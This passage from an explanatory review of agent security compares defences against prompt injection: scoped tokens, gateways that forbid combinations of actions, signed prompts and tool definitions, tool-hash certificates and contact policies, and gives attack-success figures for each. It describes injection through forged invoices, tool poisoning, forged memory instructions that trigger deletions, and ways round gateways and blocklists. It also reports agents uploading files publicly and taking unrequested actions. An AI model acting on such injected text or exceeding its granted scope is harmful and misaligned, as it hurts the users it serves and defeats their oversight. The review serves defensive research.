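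An agent can still repeat a payment that has the correct values. In an early trial of Hagverdiyev's experiment, an agent paid the same legitimate bill twice, and the scoped token allowed both payments. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) proposes CapLease, a system that counts how often an agent has used an approval. The count is tied to the approved action, so the agent can't reset it by getting a new token.

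### Two permitted actions that are harmful together

Ana's assistant may need permission to read her mail and send messages. Both permissions are common, but together they let a misled assistant send her bank statements to a stranger. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) therefore argues that testers should look at the whole sequence of actions, including what data moved and where it went.

One remedy is to divide the permissions among several agents. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, did this for software repair, with one agent running the tests and another editing the code. If a test result contains an instruction to replace a security key, the agent that reads it can't make that change. Injected actions succeeded in 3 of 75 runs with divided permissions, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under three less restrictive arrangements. The agents completed 68 of 75 repairs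 with divided permissions and 68 to 72 under the other arrangements.

Unlike Hagverdiyev, Bouras and colleagues had a language model propose the permissions. The model received only the user's request and the names of the project's files, so text inside the files couldn't influence it. The design doesn't help if a single agent needs both read and write permissions, and Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data.

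### Rules that take earlier actions into account

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a gateway that remembers what agents have done during a session. The gateway sits outside the model and checks six things before each action:

- The agent has a verified place in the delegation chain.
- The action is within its scope and budgets, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
- The action belongs to this session and task.
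- A person has approved it, if its possible impact is high.
- The gateway can record it in a log.
- It fits the task that the user declared at the start.

A scope consists of permitted resources *R*, permitted types of action *A*, permitted classes of data *D* and forbidden combinations *X*. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines their scopes:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

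Each delegation in the chain can only remove permissions or add prohibitions. If *X* contains the pair "read confidential data" and "send outside the company", an agent that has done the first can't do the second for the rest of the session. The gateway can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a document, copying it to another file and then sending the copy to a colleague.

Budgets limit quantities such as the number of irreversible actions. A sub-agent inherits what its parent has already used, so delegating doesn't reset the count. In one test with a budget of two transfers, the gateway refused the third.

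Muruaga proves that, under three assumptions, no sequence of permitted actions can lead to a forbidden outcome. For each forbidden outcome, the list must contain a combination that the outcome requires. The gateway must also decide on actions one at a time, and the list must stay fixed during the session. The first assumption is the hardest to meet because people have to write the list. When Muruaga removed one pair from it, the success rate of data theft in one benchmark rose from 0 to 39.9 percent.

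To test the gateway without relying on a model to fall for an attack, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate step. This simulates a model that the attacker fully controls. The test used 609 combinations of a task and an attack from AgentDojo:

| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
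| Deleting files or messages | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing or creating entries, such as standing orders | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's task, and the other four exploited a pair missing from the list. The gateway did much worse against attacks that need only one permitted action. In another benchmark, InjecAgent, 60.4 percent of such attacks succeeded, because Muruaga's design doesn't check the values in a call.

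The gateway also blocked useful work. Across 949 test cases, the share of completed tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 if a simulated person approved high-impact actions. In banking, it fell from 68.8 to 50.0 percent, or to 58.8 percent with approvals.

These results come from artificial tests, and Muruaga, the sole author, wrote the rules for each setting. Muruaga also devised 23 attacks on the gateway. One of them works by design, because the gateway starts a new history for each session, so an attacker can read data in one session and send it in another.

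Ana's errand shows why it is hard to forbid combinations of actions. The assistant has to read an invoice and then send money, and the fraudster's attack uses the same two steps. If the gateway forbids this combination, Ana has to declare both actions as part of the task to lift the ban. The gateway then allows payment of the forged invoice, because it doesn't check the account number.

### Actions that no service checks

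Zhou and Zhang point out that records of delegation can inform a decision, but services have to enforce the limits. A credential restrains an agent only where a service checks it, and in 2026 agents reached systems for which they had no authorization.

An agent can also do harm through a service that doesn't check whom the agent represents. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, an OpenAI agent uploaded a workbook to a public file-hosting service during training because its collaborators couldn't open the local copy. The agent was supposed to use only local files, but the service accepted the workbook and created a public download link. Narrower tokens for other services wouldn't have prevented this, and the operator would have had to control which outside addresses the agent could reach.

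## Can a credential tell an agent whose instructions to follow?

The token lets Ana's bank decide whether to carry out the assistant's requests, but the assistant can't use it to decide whose instructions to follow. Suppose the assistant reads three sentences on the same morning. Ana types "Pay invoice 4471." Her business partner's agent sends "Hold all payments until Friday." The invoice contains the line "Our account has changed, please pay today."

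The bank token contains nothing about these sentences. The mail provider can prove that it delivered the invoice, but not who wrote that line or whether Ana wants the assistant to act on it.

### Why a signature doesn't settle the matter for a model

A language model receives Ana's request, the tool descriptions and the invoice as one stream of text. The surrounding software labels each part with a role, such as "user" or "tool".

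*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers intend models to rank these roles. The system prompt (standing instructions from whoever set up the agent) outranks the user's messages, and models should treat tool results as information, never as commands. But the paper also reports that models infer who is speaking more from a text's style than from its label.

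*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave 14 open-weight models pairs of conflicting instructions and collected almost 1.9 million replies. Which instruction a model followed depended on the instructions' positions and the boundaries between messages, as well as on their roles. When both instructions were in the same message, every model followed the first one in most of its decided replies. Commercial services may behave differently because their operators add system prompts and input handling that users can't see.

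Information about the source does reach the model. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the source label from the internal activity of four models, with at least 97.5 percent accuracy. Without the labels and separators, accuracy fell to chance, so the classifiers had relied on formatting. The experiment didn't show whether this information affects what the models do.

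Ordinary software can verify that Ana signed a sentence, but if it then adds "verified: Ana" to the model's input, that label is just more text, and a fraudster can write the same words in an invoice. The signature protects Ana only if software acts on the result of the check, for example by keeping unsigned text away from the model or by blocking certain actions.

### Signed and marked prompts

The earliest of these proposals left the check to the model. In *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024), an encoder replaces each permitted command in the user's request with a string that rarely occurs in ordinary language. "Transfer" might become "qzvrk". An adjusted model should then act on "qzvrk" and ignore "transfer" when it appears in an email. The survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) reports that the encoder was a prompted GPT-4. Despite the method's name, the string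 works like a password rather than a digital signature, because anyone who learns it can use it.

In *FATH* (2024), software puts secret tags around the user's instructions and the outside text, and prompts the model to label its response to each instruction as authorized or unauthorized. A fixed program then keeps only the response with the correct authorized tag. Outside text can't change the program's rule, but if the model puts the authorized tag on its response to the fraudster's line, the program passes that response on.

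In *A2AS* (2025), software validates a hash for each prompt before the model reads it. The hash is computed from the prompt's content, origin and other details, and developers can have the software reject prompts that fail. A hash proves where a prompt came from only if an attacker can't produce a matching one, so the hash has to depend on a secret or reach the checker by a protected route. The model still decides what to do with prompts that pass.

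An agent also writes prompts of its own. From "Pay invoice 4471", the assistant might derive "Find invoice 4471 in the mailbox" for the mail agent. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes signing every prompt in such a sequence:

*σ* = Sign(*K*, H(*text* ‖ *id* ‖ *parent* ‖ *policy* ‖ *metadata*))

*K* is the agent's private key, *parent* identifies the prompt this one was derived from, and *policy* sets its limits. Each derived prompt also carries Ana's original request. Software can check that a derived prompt has only capabilities that its parent had, and a model can score how far it has drifted from the original request.

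However, the agent signs the derived prompts itself. If the forged invoice misleads the assistant into writing "Pay the new account", the assistant's software signs that prompt, and the record correctly shows that it derives from Ana's request. Only the limits or the drift score could then stop it. In PAuth, by contrast, Ana signs the task and the services compare each call with it.

### Refusing unsigned text

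Leong tested agents whose stored notes included a genuine instruction to preserve some files and a forged instruction, with a claim of higher authority, to delete them. Under a system prompt that didn't forbid deletion, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the deletion tool in all 150 trials. The claim of authority explains only part of this, because all ten models in a comparison also carried out a casual request that included a reason but no claim of authority.

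Leong then built a monitor outside the model that admits only records with a valid signature and checks each deletion against the scope of a token. In 750 trials, it rejected every forged, altered, replayed or unsigned record before it reached the model. In the other 600 trials, none of the 83 attempts to delete a file outside a token's scope succeeded. Of these, 34 used a link that pointed elsewhere, which a simple comparison of file names would have missed. Leong calls this a test of correctness, not of resistance to determined attackers, because such checks give the same answer every time.

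In a separate experiment with 37 models, replacing unsigned content with a short notice cut the average rate of unwanted deletions from 45.2 to 2.5 percent. The assistant couldn't handle Ana's mail this way, because the account number it needs is in Birch Ltd's invoice, which is unsigned outside text.

### Signed tool definitions

A model also takes in text from the tools it can use. An MCP server sends each tool's name and description, and the model uses them to choose a tool. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) addresses two attacks on this step. In tool poisoning, as the paper defines it, an attacker offers a tool that imitates a trusted one. In a rug pull, a provider gets a harmless tool approved and then changes it.

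Their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), a proposed extension to MCP, works like this for a tool that reads invoices:

1. The provider writes a definition with the tool's name, description, inputs, outputs, version and required permissions, and signs it.

2. Ana's MCP client verifies the signature before it shows the tool to her or to the model. It can hide a tool that fails.

3. Ana approves the tool. The client stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition.

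4. If the provider later sends a new version, or different content under the old version number, the client asks Ana again.

Ordinary code makes all these checks. ETDI can also use OAuth tokens to prove a tool's identity, and Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a component that tracks which tool called which and blocks forbidden sequences. They published sample code but no results from attack tests.

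The signature covers the tool's definition but not the program behind it, which runs on the provider's server. In one of their scenarios, a wallpaper tool starts searching the user's documents without any change to its name or version. They propose including a hash of the tool's technical interface in the definition, but a provider can change what a program does without changing its interface. As with A2A's signed Agent Cards, signing a description doesn't make it harmless.

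### Tying a certificate to an agent's tools

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and traced many of the problems in them to the lack of structural separation between instructions and untrusted content. One of those papers, Ziling Zhou's *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), starts from the same observation, that tool definitions and a user's words are indistinguishable inside a model. Software outside the model can still tell them apart, because the tools determine which actions are possible and the conversation determines which of those actions the agent chooses.

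Zhou's design puts a hash of the agent's complete set of tools into its certificate. Whenever the agent requests access to something, a verifier computes the hash again and requires:

H(*current tools*) = H(*certified tools*)

In Zhou's example, an agent certified to write and test code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. An ordinary certificate would remain valid, but under Zhou's scheme the hashes no longer match, and the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorizes it again. New messages in the conversation don't affect the hash. The hash covers the source code of open-source tools but only the public description of closed ones, which leaves the same gap as in ETDI.

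Zhou, who works for a technology company, reports that the basic check takes about 97 microseconds. The system detected seven staged attacks as they happened, with no false alarms. However, it could trace three attacks on the agent's behaviour, including injected content, only afterwards from its records.

Another part of the design checks that an agent really ran the model named in its certificate. The verifier repeats recorded requests and compares the answers. Suppose an attacker has swapped the model and the substitute passes *n* randomly chosen checks. The share *ε* of similar requests on which it would noticeably differ is then limited, at 99 percent confidence, by:

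*ε* ≤ 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*)

For 100 checks, this gives 4.5 percent. The mail agent could therefore offer some evidence that its answer came from the expected model. But if the forged invoice misled that model, rerunning the model on the recorded input, which includes the invoice, may well produce the same mistake, so the answer could still pass the check.

### Deciding which agents may make contact

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, control who can send an agent anything in the first place. In their Security Architecture for Governing Agentic systems, a central service called the Provider registers users and their agents. Suppose Ana has registered the mail agent there as her own:

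1. Ana gives the Provider a contact policy for the mail agent, along with a supply of one-time keys. Each rule in the policy names one or more agents and the number of keys they may use. If several rules match, the most specific one applies.

2. The assistant asks to contact the mail agent. The Provider checks the policy, hands over the mail agent's address and one key, and lowers the count by one.

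3. The two agents use this key to compute a shared secret. The mail agent creates an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, encrypts it with the secret and sends it to the assistant.

4. The assistant attaches the token to each request. The mail agent's software checks that the token belongs to the assistant and is still within its limits.

If Ana allows the assistant 15 keys and each token covers ten requests, it can make 150 requests before she has to renew its access. She can also change the policy to stop an agent from getting new keys.

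Syros and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack, such as using another agent's token or registering a copy of an agent without a human user. The code stopped seven. In the eighth, the malicious agent had a valid token, and the victim accepted its messages until the token reached its limit. With agents on different continents, the system added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 and 365 seconds.

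All of this depends on the Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows that a compromised Provider can admit users without checking their identity, issue extra keys or ignore contact policies. Having several servers agree on every decision gives the strongest protection, but it cuts throughput to roughly 1 percent of the original for the most common requests. Monitoring the Provider's logs keeps about 95 percent of throughput and having users' agents send test requests keeps about 85 percent, but these two methods detect misconduct instead of preventing it.

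### The case for deciding outside the model

| Proposal | What ordinary code can refuse | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-Prompt | Nothing | Recognising the secret string |
| FATH | A response without the right tag | Which response gets the tag |
| A2AS | An altered prompt | How to act on an intact one |
| Protecting Context and Prompts | A derived prompt with extra capabilities | Whether it still serves the request |
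| Leong's monitor | Unsigned records, and deletions out of scope | Whether a permitted deletion is wanted |
| ETDI | An unsigned or changed definition | Whether to use the tool, and for what |
| Zhou's certificates | Access with uncertified tools | How to use the certified ones |
| SAGA | Contact from an agent that isn't allowed | Whether to do what an allowed agent asks |

Leong argues that something outside the model has to enforce limits on admission and scope if those limits must hold whatever the model does. A model cannot verify a claim of authority in the text it is reading. Leong also tried defences that consisted of instructions to the model. They worked on some models but not others, and rewording the attack got around them on vulnerable models.

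Even measuring a model's reliability is hard. Leong ran 14,294 trials with varied prompts, and the average rate of unwanted deletions was 1.2, 12.9 or 20.2 percent, depending on which calls counted. The first version of the paper gave only the lowest figure, and Leong has since corrected it. Models did much better when the system prompt forbade deletion, with a rate of 1.76 percent in 7,500 trials using a new set of attacks. That is a good reason to write clear system prompts, but a bank wouldn't accept one as its only safeguard on payments.

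Rashidi describes a similar view among researchers who treat the model as an untrusted component. The experiments that replayed models' requests under scoped tokens support this view for actions outside the token's scope.

Code outside the model can also fail if its rules are badly written. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands for agents, collected from GitHub. Between 69 and 98.6 percent of the lists could be circumvented, depending on the kind of bypass. A list of permitted actions is usually safer than a list of forbidden ones, but it can also contain mistakes.

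### The case for the model's judgment

The other position starts from the problems that valid credentials don't solve. In Leong's tests, a deputy with a valid token still caused deletions within the token's scope in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor had no grounds to refuse them, because the token was genuine and covered the files.

An authenticated request can still be harmful. Suppose Ana's bookkeeping agent has permission to delete mail and asks the mail agent to remove all invoices older than a year. The request passes every check, but if Ana needs those invoices for a tax audit and nobody has written a rule about audits, the only remaining safeguard is for the mail agent to notice the problem and ask her before deleting them.

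Rashidi makes the same point about access rules in general. They determine whether a type of action is allowed, not whether the user wants this particular action now. Rashidi cites a test in which some coding agents, given harmless tasks, did things they had permission to do but nobody had asked for. For Claude Code, the rate rose from 0 to 17.1 percent when the researchers removed the sentence stating the task's limits. This shows why judgment matters and how much it can depend on wording.

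*PROVISO* (2026) tries to make that judgment more systematic by having a model examine each call before it runs. The model is instructed to treat the user's first request as the only source of authority, and tool results as untrusted evidence. A call should pass only if the request would still justify the action and its important values with any untrusted instructions removed. A trained component then turns the model's findings into a decision to allow or block the call.

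For invoice 4471, the checking model can discard "please pay today" as an instruction. The new account number is harder to judge because Ana asked the assistant to pay an invoice, and looking up the account number is part of that job. The model has to decide whether the number is a fact she wanted the assistant to find or part of the fraud. Zhou and Zhang's rule that information may inform a decision without granting authority doesn't settle this, because the number can be false even when it is treated only as information.

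The evidence for outside enforcement is stronger, but it concerns forged records and actions beyond the scope, which can be decided by a fixed rule. It doesn't show that an agent can do without judgment inside the scope. Outside enforcement and the model's judgment can work together if that judgment can only restrict what the credential allows. The assistant can then refuse a permitted payment or ask Ana about it, but it can't approve one that the bank's rules forbid.

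The message from Ana's partner, "Hold all payments until Friday", remains a problem even if both of them sign everything. The signatures would prove that Ana wants the invoice paid and that her partner wants to wait. If the two have already agreed that both must approve a payment, the bank can enforce that rule. Otherwise, the assistant has to choose between two genuine instructions or ask Ana and her partner to agree on one.
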